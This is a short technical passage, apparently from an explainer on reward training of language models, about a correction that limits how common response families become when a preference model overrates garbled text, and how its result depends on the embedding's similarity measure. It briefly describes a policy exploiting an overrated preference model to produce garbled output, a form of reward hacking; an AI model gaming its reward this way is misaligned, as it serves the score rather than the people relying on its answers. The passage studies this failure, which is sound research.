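The last version restores a's share without making the garbled response common. It is also the easiest to estimate. A developer could sample 1,000 responses to a prompt from the reference policy and count how many resemble y, but this would take a lot of compute over many prompts and would not give a reliable estimate for families much rarer than one in a thousand. The limit also applies to each family separately, so a preference model that overrates hundreds of unrelated kinds of garbled text could still make such text common.

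This correction depends on the similarity measure as much as weighted reward training does. Suppose the 90% that the reference policy gives to b is split evenly among nine wordings, and the embedding puts each wording in its own family. The correction then treats a and the nine wordings as ten separate answers, and the chance of a falls back to 23%.
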